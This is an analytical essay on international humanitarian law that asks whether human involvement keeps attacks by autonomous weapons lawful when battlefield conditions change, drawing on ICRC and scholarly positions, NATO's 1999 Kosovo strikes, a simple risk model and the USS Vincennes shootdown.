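# Whether Human Involvement Is Enough to Keep Attacks Lawful When Battlefield Conditions Change

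## What does the law require, and what counts as human involvement?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight and whom they must protect. It applies whatever technology armed forces use, including software that finds targets and weapons that select and strike targets on their own. Many governments hold that such tools can stay within the law if people remain involved in their use. In 2019 the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva affirmed that human judgement is "essential in order to ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, cites that statement and a similar one by 70 states in 2022.

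Whether involvement is enough is less clear, for two reasons. First, a person may approve a strike or switch on a weapon because of a situation that has changed by the time the weapon hits, perhaps in a way nobody predicted. Second, people may follow rapid change less well than machines do, in which case a rule that keeps them in the decision could make some attacks worse. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) reports that Russia made a version of this second argument in a 2020 paper for the Geneva talks. In Russia's view, autonomous weapons remove mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by ethical, religious or moral attitudes, and so make unintentional attacks on civilians less likely.

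### The rules on attacks

The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Some states have not joined it, but lawyers generally consider its central rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds every party to a conflict. The treaty defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a ship's crew that shoots down an incoming missile carries out an attack just as a bomber crew does.

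Distinction, the subject of Articles 48, 51 and 52, means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a hotel becomes one only through something like its use as a barracks. A patrol may fire at an enemy rifleman but not at the shopkeeper across the street. It may not fire at the rifleman once he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, provided that he then does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. If the patrol doubts whether someone is a civilian, it must treat that person as one. Article 51 also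 forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as shelling a whole district because enemy troops are somewhere inside it.

The proportionality rule limits the civilian harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, an enemy supply truck is a lawful target, but if it stops beside a full apartment block, a bomb that would also bring down the block would almost certainly break the rule. Using the same bomb when the truck is on an empty road would not. The treaty contains no formula for "excessive", and the ICRC includes foreseeable indirect harm in the calculation, such as the effects on a city's residents when a strike damages critical infrastructure. Because the rule concerns the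 harm and advantage expected before the attack, the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, which are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A commander who wants to destroy a headquarters in an office district might check that morning's drone footage, pick a smaller bomb, and strike at night, when the neighbouring offices are empty.

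These duties are limited to what is "feasible", which means practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. A unit with a surveillance drone overhead can usually take another look before it fires, while a unit under fire without a drone may have only what its soldiers can see. Lawyers also judge the decision on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time, not on what investigators find later.

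Commanders must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need, and keep it up to date until the launch and, where they can, during the attack. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot choose a weapon too fast for anyone to intervene and then claim that intervention was not feasible. If another available weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and reduce the harm, the attacker may have been obliged to use it instead.

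### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a single definition, but the ICRC uses one very close to this, as do Boulanin and colleagues. After activation, the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, for example, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile. A target profile is a stored description of a target, such as the shape and heat signature of a type of military vehicle.

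A weapon can fit this definition without using artificial intelligence. Landmines fit it, as do the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against missiles, at least in their automatic modes, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock onto a target a person has already chosen.

The user of an AWS knows what kind of target it should strike, but usually does not know which one, or exactly when and where. As Boulanin and colleagues explain, this lets people decide to use force further in advance than they could with older weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. That is part of the appeal for armed forces, because an AWS can react faster than a crew and keep working when the enemy has cut communications. The main legal difficulty is that those assumptions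 may turn out to be wrong.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. For example, it might compare satellite images and flag a building as a probable command post, after which an officer decides whether and how to attack it. An AWS needs no further human decision once it has found its target. Equipment can switch between the two categories if it has one mode in which an operator confirms each target and another in which nobody does.

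### What people can do, and when

Human involvement can come before, during or after an attack, and most attacks combine several kinds.

People set the weapon's operating limits before it is activated. Engineers design the target profile. States party to Additional Protocol I must determine, under Article 36, whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A commander then decides where to use it, for how long and against what. For example, the commander might restrict a loitering munition to attacking one model of air-defence radar, in a ten-kilometre square of empty desert, for half an hour. In the ICRC's view, legality depends heavily on these limits, because the user must be able to judge in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it.

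Some people regard these limits as full human control. A post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks, so the choice is between a decision that a person makes live and a decision process that a person specified earlier. One reader objected that this becomes hard to accept once a weapon can learn, since its programmers cannot anticipate everything it might learn. The reply was that developers would have to constrain the learning beforehand so that any new behaviour stayed within acceptable bounds. That is a reasonable answer for behaviour that developers can test, but it is less reassuring for the situations at issue here, which they never thought of.

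People can also approve each target. Most weapons have always worked this way, and so do decision-support systems if their users take their role seriously. Approval lets a person consider a particular vehicle or building, with the information available that day, instead of a general category. But it takes time, and it requires a working connection if the weapon is far away.

A third possibility is to let the weapon select and strike targets while a person supervises and can stop it. Defensive guns on ships often work like this, and the ICRC reports that people supervise almost all AWS in real time, with mines the main exception. If the supervisor hesitates, the strike goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not fire. Supervision therefore protects civilians only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it and acts before the weapon fires. The ICRC wants designers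 to let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time, and to fit weapons that do not allow this with a mechanism that destroys or disables them.

Review after an attack comes too late to protect the people the weapon has hit, but it can prevent later mistakes, for instance by showing that a target profile keeps matching the wrong kind of truck. It also allows courts and commanders to establish who was responsible. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a condition of lawful use, because nobody can hold a weapon's users or their state to account without being able to trace what the weapon did back to those users.

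Several people often share the decision to use an autonomous weapon system. An engineer, an intelligence analyst, a commander and an operator may each make part of it, months and continents apart. Some states and experts think that one person, normally the commander, must make the legal judgements and answer for the weapon's use. Others think that the whole chain of command can share that responsibility, as it already does in much of modern warfare. Boulanin and colleagues find that international humanitarian law does not clearly settle the matter. When people share a decision, each may assume that someone else has checked it.

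Military writers often reduce all this to three labels. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike a target without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the weapon can strike by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. These labels describe only the period between activation and strike, so they leave out any limits set beforehand. A careful commander may have set tight limits on a weapon that nobody can stop once it is active. The labels also don't show how well a person in the loop can judge a target. That person may have three seconds, a blurred image and no way of telling why the software chose the building.

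Human involvement is any part a person plays in an attack, while human control is involvement that lets a person understand, direct and limit what the weapon does. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is involved but has very little control.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

When governments say that human involvement ensures compliance with IHL, they may mean any of three things, and arguments about autonomous weapons often switch between these meanings.

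They may mean that no attack can be lawful without human involvement. In a minimal sense, every AWS as defined above requires human involvement, because a person has to activate it. The stronger versions say that a person must make the legal judgements about an attack, or must be able to step in after activation. Some people hold these views because they think today's machines are not good enough, which could change as machines improve. Others think IHL requires human judgement however good machines become, but states dispute this reading.

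They may mean that human involvement is enough to make an attack lawful. Taken literally, this is wrong, because people made every targeting decision in past wars and many of their attacks were unlawful. A more serious version is that the right kind of involvement, by trained people with enough time and information, is enough to bring an attack up to the legal standard even when conditions change. That version is worth testing, but someone must first specify the right kind of involvement. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that IHL does not specify in general what type and degree of human-machine interaction it requires.

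Or they may mean only that involvement makes compliance more likely. This is an empirical claim that always involves a comparison, whether with the same weapon unsupervised, a different weapon or a machine that makes the choice alone. It could easily be true for some tasks and false for others. An analyst with an hour to study a suspected bunker may well catch software's mistake, while a sailor with a few seconds to judge an incoming missile may add nothing, or may stop the ship from defending itself.

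A search warrant illustrates the difference between the first two claims. The police often need a warrant to search a house lawfully, but having one does not make everything they do inside lawful. Similarly, the 2019 statement from Geneva calls human judgement "essential", which means that it is necessary. Readers could easily take the phrase "in order to ensure" as a promise that judgement will also be enough.

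Evidence about one claim may not bear on another. If trials showed that a machine misidentified fewer vehicles than trained gunners did, that would undermine the idea that human involvement makes compliance more likely, at least for that task. It would not refute the view that the law reserves the decision to people. Likewise, a treaty that made human approval compulsory would not make anyone better at approving targets. Russia's argument about operator error bears on whether human involvement helps, but does not by itself show that the law allows states to do without it.

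### What "ensure" can mean

The meaning of "ensure" also matters. Lawyers distinguish duties to achieve a result from duties to behave in a certain way, and many of the relevant duties are of the second kind. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and they must weigh the harm they expect. They may never knowingly aim at civilians, whatever precautions they take. But a commander who makes every feasible check and still reasonably mistakes a civilian building for a military one has not necessarily broken the law, even if people die.

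The more useful meaning of "ensure" is that the people responsible have taken every reasonable step to keep the attack lawful. IHL does not require a guarantee that no weapon will ever hit the wrong person, and neither human involvement nor a machine could provide one. The ICRC uses the word in a similar way. It writes that users of an AWS must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, which sounds absolute, but adds that to do so they need to account for relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

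Compliance with the law depends on what the attackers knew, what they could have found out and what they could have done about it, which complicates any comparison between people and machines. A count of civilians struck by mistake measures only the results. Civilians can die in an attack by a careful unit that followed the law, and a reckless attack can be unlawful even if nobody is hurt. Fewer mistakes are good for civilians and are evidence about compliance, but they don't prove that the attackers complied.

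Unpredictability is also no excuse under a standard of reasonable conduct. The ICRC regards it as unlawful to use a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because it considers this comparable to firing blind. The same reasoning applies to the weapon's surroundings. A commander who knows that refugees are moving towards an area has foreseen a change there, even without knowing when they will arrive, and must set the weapon's limits accordingly.

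## How can a change in conditions make a lawful attack unlawful?

Some time always passes between the decision to attack and the impact. The delay is a fraction of a second for a rifle shot and perhaps half a minute for a guided bomb, but it can be hours for a loitering munition that has to find its own target. In that time, a target can lose its military character, civilians can arrive, or the reason for the attack can disappear.

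Such a change does not automatically mean the attackers have broken the law. They break it if they should have allowed for the change before launching the weapon, or if they learned of it in time to stop but carried on.

### What can change

The fastest changes are in people's legal status. IHL protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are defenceless through wounds or sickness. The ICRC treats this protection as part of the principle of distinction and points out that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. Even someone watching may find the change hard to recognise. States disagree on what a white flag means, with Belgium and France reading it as surrender and Canada and the United States as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to aim it.

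Civilians can change status too, since they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for his own gain, but attackers may target him while he is doing so if his aim is to help the enemy, and the two thefts could look identical from the air.

Objects usually change status more slowly, but the change may be invisible. A bus that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. When the owner gets it back, it is a civilian object again, although its shape and engine heat have not changed. An attacker who relies on yesterday's intelligence about the bus may therefore fail in the duty to verify the target and hit a civilian object. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026),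 by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, cites a similar example from the British military manual, in which a headquarters building stops being a military objective once the unit inside has deployed elsewhere. The status of tanks, warships and military radars is more stable because they are military by nature rather than by use.

Civilians who come close to a lawful target change the proportionality calculation, though not the target's status. Their presence may also require new precautions, such as waiting until they leave or using a smaller bomb. With an AWS, the civilians may also trigger the strike themselves. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of a military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape. If the user could reasonably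 expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger the weapon, activating it would be an indiscriminate attack, however few civilians were near the intended targets.

The military advantage of an attack can also shrink or disappear, which affects two rules. A bridge that enemy forces were about to cross may stop being a military objective when they turn back, because destroying it no longer offers a definite advantage. Even if the object remains a lawful target, a smaller advantage justifies less civilian harm. Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions against radars to open a path for bombers. The ICRC accepts that the commander may assess the value of each strike in light of the whole operation, provided the operation has defined limits. If the air force then cancels the bombers, destroying each remaining radar is worth less, and civilian harm that was acceptable an hour earlier may now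 be excessive. The munitions' sensors could not detect this change, because the radars look the same and only the attacker's plans have changed. Someone would have to update the munitions or recall them.

Weather and deception can affect whether an attack is lawful even if the target has not changed. Fog, darkness, smoke or a false satellite signal can leave attackers unable to tell what their weapon will hit, which affects the duty to verify and the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Crews using guided bombs already need to know that smoke can block a laser and that an enemy can fake a GPS signal. The ICRC argues that users of an AWS need the same kind of knowledge about its sensors and algorithms, including how they perform at night, in bad weather and against an enemy trying to fool them. Deception is normal in war, so a user who has only seen a weapon perform well on a clear test range does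 not yet know enough.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the target is not a military objective, if it has special protection, as hospitals do, or if the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty separates this duty from those of the people who plan and decide on attacks. According to Sari, the drafters gave two reasons for this in their 1973 commentary: earlier observations may prove partly wrong, and circumstances may have changed profoundly since the attack was planned.

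The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only once the problem "becomes apparent", so someone has to receive the information, understand it and still be able to act on it. Suspending an attack is often more practical than cancelling it, because the attackers can check the target and then resume.

An attack in Kosovo in 1999 shows how long this can take. On 14 April, NATO pilots bombed vehicles near Djakovica that they took for Serbian military convoys. Many of the vehicles carried refugees, and some 70 to 75 people died. A committee later reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and reconstructed the attack. The first bomb fell at about 11:10. At about 12:40 someone expressed doubt about the target, because Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13:00 an order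 suspended the attacks until NATO could verify the target. The committee credited the aircrews with stopping as soon as they suspected that civilians were present. The response looks slower in the committee's own timeline, in which about 20 minutes passed between the doubt and the order, and one aircraft dropped three bombs between 12:35 and 12:45.

Governments disagree about whether the duty to cancel or suspend an attack includes a duty to remain able to do so. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts believe it requires supervising an AWS and keeping the power to stop it. Those states and experts also cite the wider obligation in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a duty of constant supervision would cast doubt on the lawfulness of ordinary "fire-and-forget" missiles, which nobody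 can recall after launch. They also question how much a supervisor can add when fighting happens at machine speed.

The point about missiles is fair, but it does not easily extend to every AWS. When a crew fires a missile at a tank it has just identified, it has already chosen its target, and conditions have perhaps a minute to change. A munition that searches for hours leaves much more time for change, and its user has not seen the eventual target. The ICRC says that neither instructions given before an attack nor technical features, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, are sufficient precautions on their own, though it does not claim that every weapon must be recallable.

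### The Grdelica railway bridge

Two days before the convoy attack, on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serbian forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing at the time, and both guided bombs hit it. The ICTY committee reported that at least 10 people were killed and at least 15 injured, while Human Rights Watch, in *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000), put civilian deaths at 20.

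The first bomb was already in flight when the train came into view. A crew member was guiding it from many miles away, concentrating on one point on the bridge on a screen about five inches wide. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late for the crew to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed NATO's cockpit video, disputed the speed of the footage. He concluded that the crew had much longer to react and had hit the train on purpose.

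The committee replied that even if Wenz's estimate was right, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, while flying in a fast aircraft and doing several other tasks. It also noted that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It found that the crew had not deliberately targeted the train and that the first strike did not justify an investigation.

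The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective, so the train's arrival raised questions of proportionality and precautions but did not make the target civilian. The duty to cancel could protect the passengers only if somebody recognised the train while there was still time to steer the bomb away, and the committee's reasoning about the first bomb concerns those few seconds. But trains are to be expected on a railway bridge, and a precaution taken hours earlier, such as choosing a time when no train was due, could have done more to protect the passengers than faster reactions.

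By the time of the second bomb, the crew knew about the train. According to Clark, the pilot realised he had hit it, believed he still had to accomplish his mission, and circled back. He aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. But the train had slid forward after the first impact, and smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second bomb approached, so that bomb hit the train too.

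Dropping the second bomb was a new decision in changed conditions. The crew had reason to think there were survivors on or near the bridge, and could not see clearly what was there. Clark called the bridge relatively long, but Wenz estimated that it was 50 metres long, about the length of two passenger carriages, so aiming at the far end left little margin. Destroying the bridge still had military value, but the pilot's belief that he had to complete the mission does not explain why he could not wait until the smoke had cleared. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) criticised NATO for failing to suspend the attack once it was evident that the first bomb had struck civilians.

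The ICTY committee was divided over whether the crew had acted recklessly in the second strike, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it. This was not a finding that NATO took every feasible precaution, because the committee was considering whether to open a criminal investigation, and attackers can fall short of Article 57 without committing a crime. A person guided both bombs, but probably had too little time to intervene before the first one hit. The crew went ahead with the second strike even though they had more time and knew the most important fact.

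### When does an autonomous attack begin?

At Grdelica the crew chose a target for each bomb before releasing it. The user of an AWS makes no such choice, so it is less clear when the attack begins and by when the user must have completed the legal assessments. Additional Protocol I defines an attack but does not specify when one starts or ends.

In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC takes the view that each instance in which an AWS selects and strikes a target is an attack, and that this attack begins when someone activates the weapon. One reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and the weapon needs no human decision between activation and strike. The other is an analogy with mines, since a 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine, rather than when a vehicle drives over it.

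Users must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes. Suppose a commander activates a weapon for four hours over a stretch of road to destroy armoured vehicles. Besides knowing what is on the road at the start, the commander must consider who could be beside an armoured vehicle in the fourth hour, what else might match the target profile by then, and whether destroying the vehicles would still serve any purpose. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, such as using the weapon only against targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same until the strike. It repeated the test when it reissued the paper in March 2026.

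Others place the start of an attack later, or at least leave that possibility open. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper in which the United States wrote that the "mere activation" of a weapon system might not be an attack. They also describe an approach on which an attack begins when it directly endangers a person or object. That might be when the weapon selects a target, when it first identifies a possible one, or even when it is activated, since from then on everyone in the area is potentially in danger. The comparison with mines may also have an exception, because some weapons are activated far away and only start searching when they reach their operating area.

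Sari challenges the ICRC more directly. He divides target verification into four tasks:

- gathering information
- assessing how reliable it is
- deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category
- confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one that the other steps concerned

A user can decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, but Article 57 requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", and nobody has yet found the particular radar. On this reading, the user cannot complete the verification at activation. The user cannot assess proportionality then either, because nobody can weigh the harm and advantage of attacking an unidentified target.

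His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a match. The manufacturer says it automatically aborts the attack if the radar stops emitting before impact. The weapon therefore does part of the verification after launch and can respond to one kind of change, but this procedure does not account for civilians who have arrived beside a radar that is still transmitting.

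Sari gives users three ways to comply with the duties they cannot complete in advance, rather than excusing them from those duties. They can bring a person back in to judge proportionality once the weapon has found a target, which slows the weapon down. They can automate the judgement, which he considers beyond current AI. Or they can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it less useful and is difficult where civilian buildings are common.

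The textual argument is strong, since it is hard to verify an object that nobody has found. But the ICRC's approach guards against the real danger that users might activate a weapon and leave the difficult assessment until later, when no person is involved. The two views also differ less in practice than they seem to, because neither allows a commander to ignore foreseeable changes, and IHL covers planning as well as the attack itself. They differ most over a weapon that can reliably recheck its target after launch. Sari's reading gives that ability a legal role, whereas the ICRC still requires the user to have judged beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful.

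A related dispute is over how much activity counts as one attack. Kwik, in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), points out that if every shot is a separate attack, and a commander must make a legal judgement for each, AWS are impossible to use lawfully. If everything after one activation is a single attack, one judgement could cover a great deal of shooting. In a worked example from the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, the same engagement comes to 13 attacks when counted by shots and eight when counted by targets. Kwik prefers to group strikes that are close together in time and space as one attack. The way attacks are counted determines how often the commander's duty to verify or cancel arises, and so how often the commander must reassess the attack when conditions change.

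### Changes that nobody could foresee

Attackers must verify their targets, but only as far as is feasible. Sari traces this standard to negotiations in the 1970s, when the ICRC offered two drafts. One would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives, while the other would have required them to take all reasonable steps to do so. Britain objected that the first would create an unrealistic absolute obligation, and governments settled on requiring attackers to do everything feasible.

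An attacker who could not have foreseen a change or learned of it in time has not broken the duty to take precautions. For example, a weapon might be active for 20 minutes over a desert training ground that has been empty of civilians for months. A bus driver escaping a fire at a distant factory takes an unmapped track, and the weapon strikes the bus. If the commander had made every feasible check, the passengers' deaths would not by themselves make the attack unlawful. But if the commander learns about the bus while the weapon is still circling and can stop it, the duty to cancel the attack applies at once, even though nobody could have predicted the bus.

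Most changes are easier to foresee than that. Commanders rarely know when an enemy soldier will surrender, but they know that soldiers surrender, that fog forms, that enemies use decoys and that people flee from fighting along roads, so they have to plan for such events. Experience also makes more changes foreseeable. Clark said that after the Djakovica attack NATO became very cautious about striking anything that moved on the roads. A commander who made the same mistake a month later would have had a weaker excuse.

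The treaty sets no percentage for how likely a foreseeable change must be before it rules out an attack, and states do not even agree on how sure an attacker must be about a target already in view. Sari reports that Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. He thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, and that the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

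### How time and area affect the risk

A simple model shows why the length of an attack matters so much. Suppose that civilian vehicles which match a weapon's target profile enter its area at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one enters during T hours is:

1 − exp(−rT)

This follows from dividing the T hours into n very short intervals. The chance of an arrival in each is about rT/n, so the chance of no arrival in any of them is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, that approaches exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one arrival is 1 − exp(−rT).

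The rates below are invented for illustration. The first is an average of one vehicle every five hours. The second is four times as high, assuming that an area four times as large receives four times as many vehicles.

| Time active | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 (four times the area) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | 18% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 99% |

A judgement that the area is free of such vehicles may therefore be reasonable for a quarter of an hour but quite unreasonable for an afternoon. Sari cites a search time of 2.5 hours for the Harpy, an existing weapon, although it looks for radars rather than vehicles. At the rates above, the chance of a vehicle arriving in that time would be 39% in the smaller area and 86% in the larger one.

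The model assumes that the area contains no matching civilian vehicles at the start, that the average rate stays constant, and that vehicles arrive independently. It also assumes that arrivals increase in proportion to the area. If all the traffic came evenly across the boundary, a square with four times the area would have only twice the perimeter, and r would be 0.4. The chance over two hours would then be 55% instead of 80%.

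The least realistic assumption in a war is that vehicles arrive independently, because refugees often travel together. If vehicles came only in convoys of ten, with the same average of 0.2 vehicles per hour, the chance that any arrived within two hours would fall to about 4%, but ten would arrive at once.

A vehicle that enters the area will also not necessarily be struck. The weapon has to detect it, match it to the profile and still have ammunition, and a supervisor may step in. If one in ten of the vehicles that entered were struck, independently of the others, the rate of strikes would be a tenth of r, and the chance of at least one in two hours would be about 4% in the smaller area and 15% in the larger one. A civilian car that never triggers the weapon could still be in danger if it is next to a military vehicle that does.

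In practice r changes, sometimes within minutes. When shelling starts in a nearby town, a road that carried one car every five hours may carry fifty in an hour. A commander who learns of the shelling can no longer rely on the original figure and has to reassess the attack, suspending it if necessary.

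## How well do people keep up with fast-changing situations?

Before a commander can reassess an attack because of nearby shelling, someone has to notice the shelling, realise that it will send families onto the road, and estimate how soon they will reach the weapon's area. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into the same three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A failure at any level can mean that nobody acts on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

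### Attention, stress and expectation

People miss things more easily than most expect. They can follow only a few things at once, and working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use, holds only a handful of items. Simons and Schlosser (2017) tested 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers in a simulated traffic stop of a driver who had run a stop sign. A gun lay in full view on the dashboard. Although they had been trained to look for threats, 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers failed to notice it while they were busy with the driver.

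Stress and exhaustion make this worse. Lieberman and colleagues (2005), in *The Fog of War*, gave the same computer tests to US Army Ranger officers and to trainees hoping to join the Navy SEALs, before and during simulated combat. Vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning deteriorated badly in both groups, more than they usually do after drinking alcohol. The exercises combined several kinds of strain, so the results do not separate the effects of fatigue from those of fear.

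People who notice an object still have to interpret it, and their expectations influence how they do so. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Heller describes several experiments while arguing that machines will eventually follow IHL better than soldiers. In one series, by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants briefly saw Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets, and had to decide as fast as possible whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. They could tell a gun from a phone equally well whoever held it, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Heller describes the participants as police officers, although the 2002 paper he cites tested students and other members of the public.

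Fleming and colleagues ran a similar test on American military cadets in 2010. The cadets saw a man's face and then decided whether to shoot someone holding either a gun or an object such as a drill. They mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. These results suggest that soldiers may unknowingly apply their state's standard of certainty more loosely to some people than to others.

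Recent experience also affects judgement through availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. In Heller's example, a lieutenant who has seen roadside bombs explode will probably expect more of them than one who has only read about them. That expectation can be reasonable, since a recent attack is real evidence of danger, but it is a mistake to treat the memory of an attack as evidence about a particular stranger.

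Anchoring and confirmation bias matter most when conditions change. Anchoring means adjusting an initial judgement too little when new information arrives. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports an existing belief, or reading ambiguous evidence as support for it. Investigators found signs of this in two attacks by American forces, one decided within minutes and the other after eight hours of surveillance.

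### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, but the ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which had recorded the aircraft's position and movement second by second.

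The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that its air force shared with airlines. The crew's identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the aircraft appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

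About three minutes after the ship detected the airliner, the supervisor announced a possible F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and he had seen a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area his equipment was querying did not move unless he moved it by hand. He was probably still querying the airfield after the airliner had left, and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

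The military code appeared once and did not return, but an operator had already labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screen in the ship's command centre, and the crew addressed some of their radio warnings to an "Iranian F-14". They also called on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening. The captain, William Rogers, took the silence as one of several signs that the aircraft was hostile.

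The largest discrepancy concerned altitude:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 20 | about 10,000 ft | already descending |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 12 | 12,370 ft | a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 ft |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

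The right-hand column lists several people's mistakes. Others remembered altitudes that matched the tapes, and Fogarty found that the captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Some of the errors may have arisen afterwards. One operator recalled 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude while it was falling into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

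But some of the false reports reached the captain before he fired. The tactical information coordinator, who passed aircraft data to the other operators, repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on as fact. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. He had not looked at the display in front of him, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing.

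A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. Fogarty agreed that stress and unconscious distortion may have played a major role. He also said the coordinator might simply have mixed up range and altitude on his display, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. Range falls steadily as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. The case for confirmation bias is strong, but the inquiry did not prove it.

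The crew had very little time to find the mistake. They detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He knew of a possible threat for only about four of those minutes and spent most of them on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the command centre. The large screens he used could not show altitude as it changed. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

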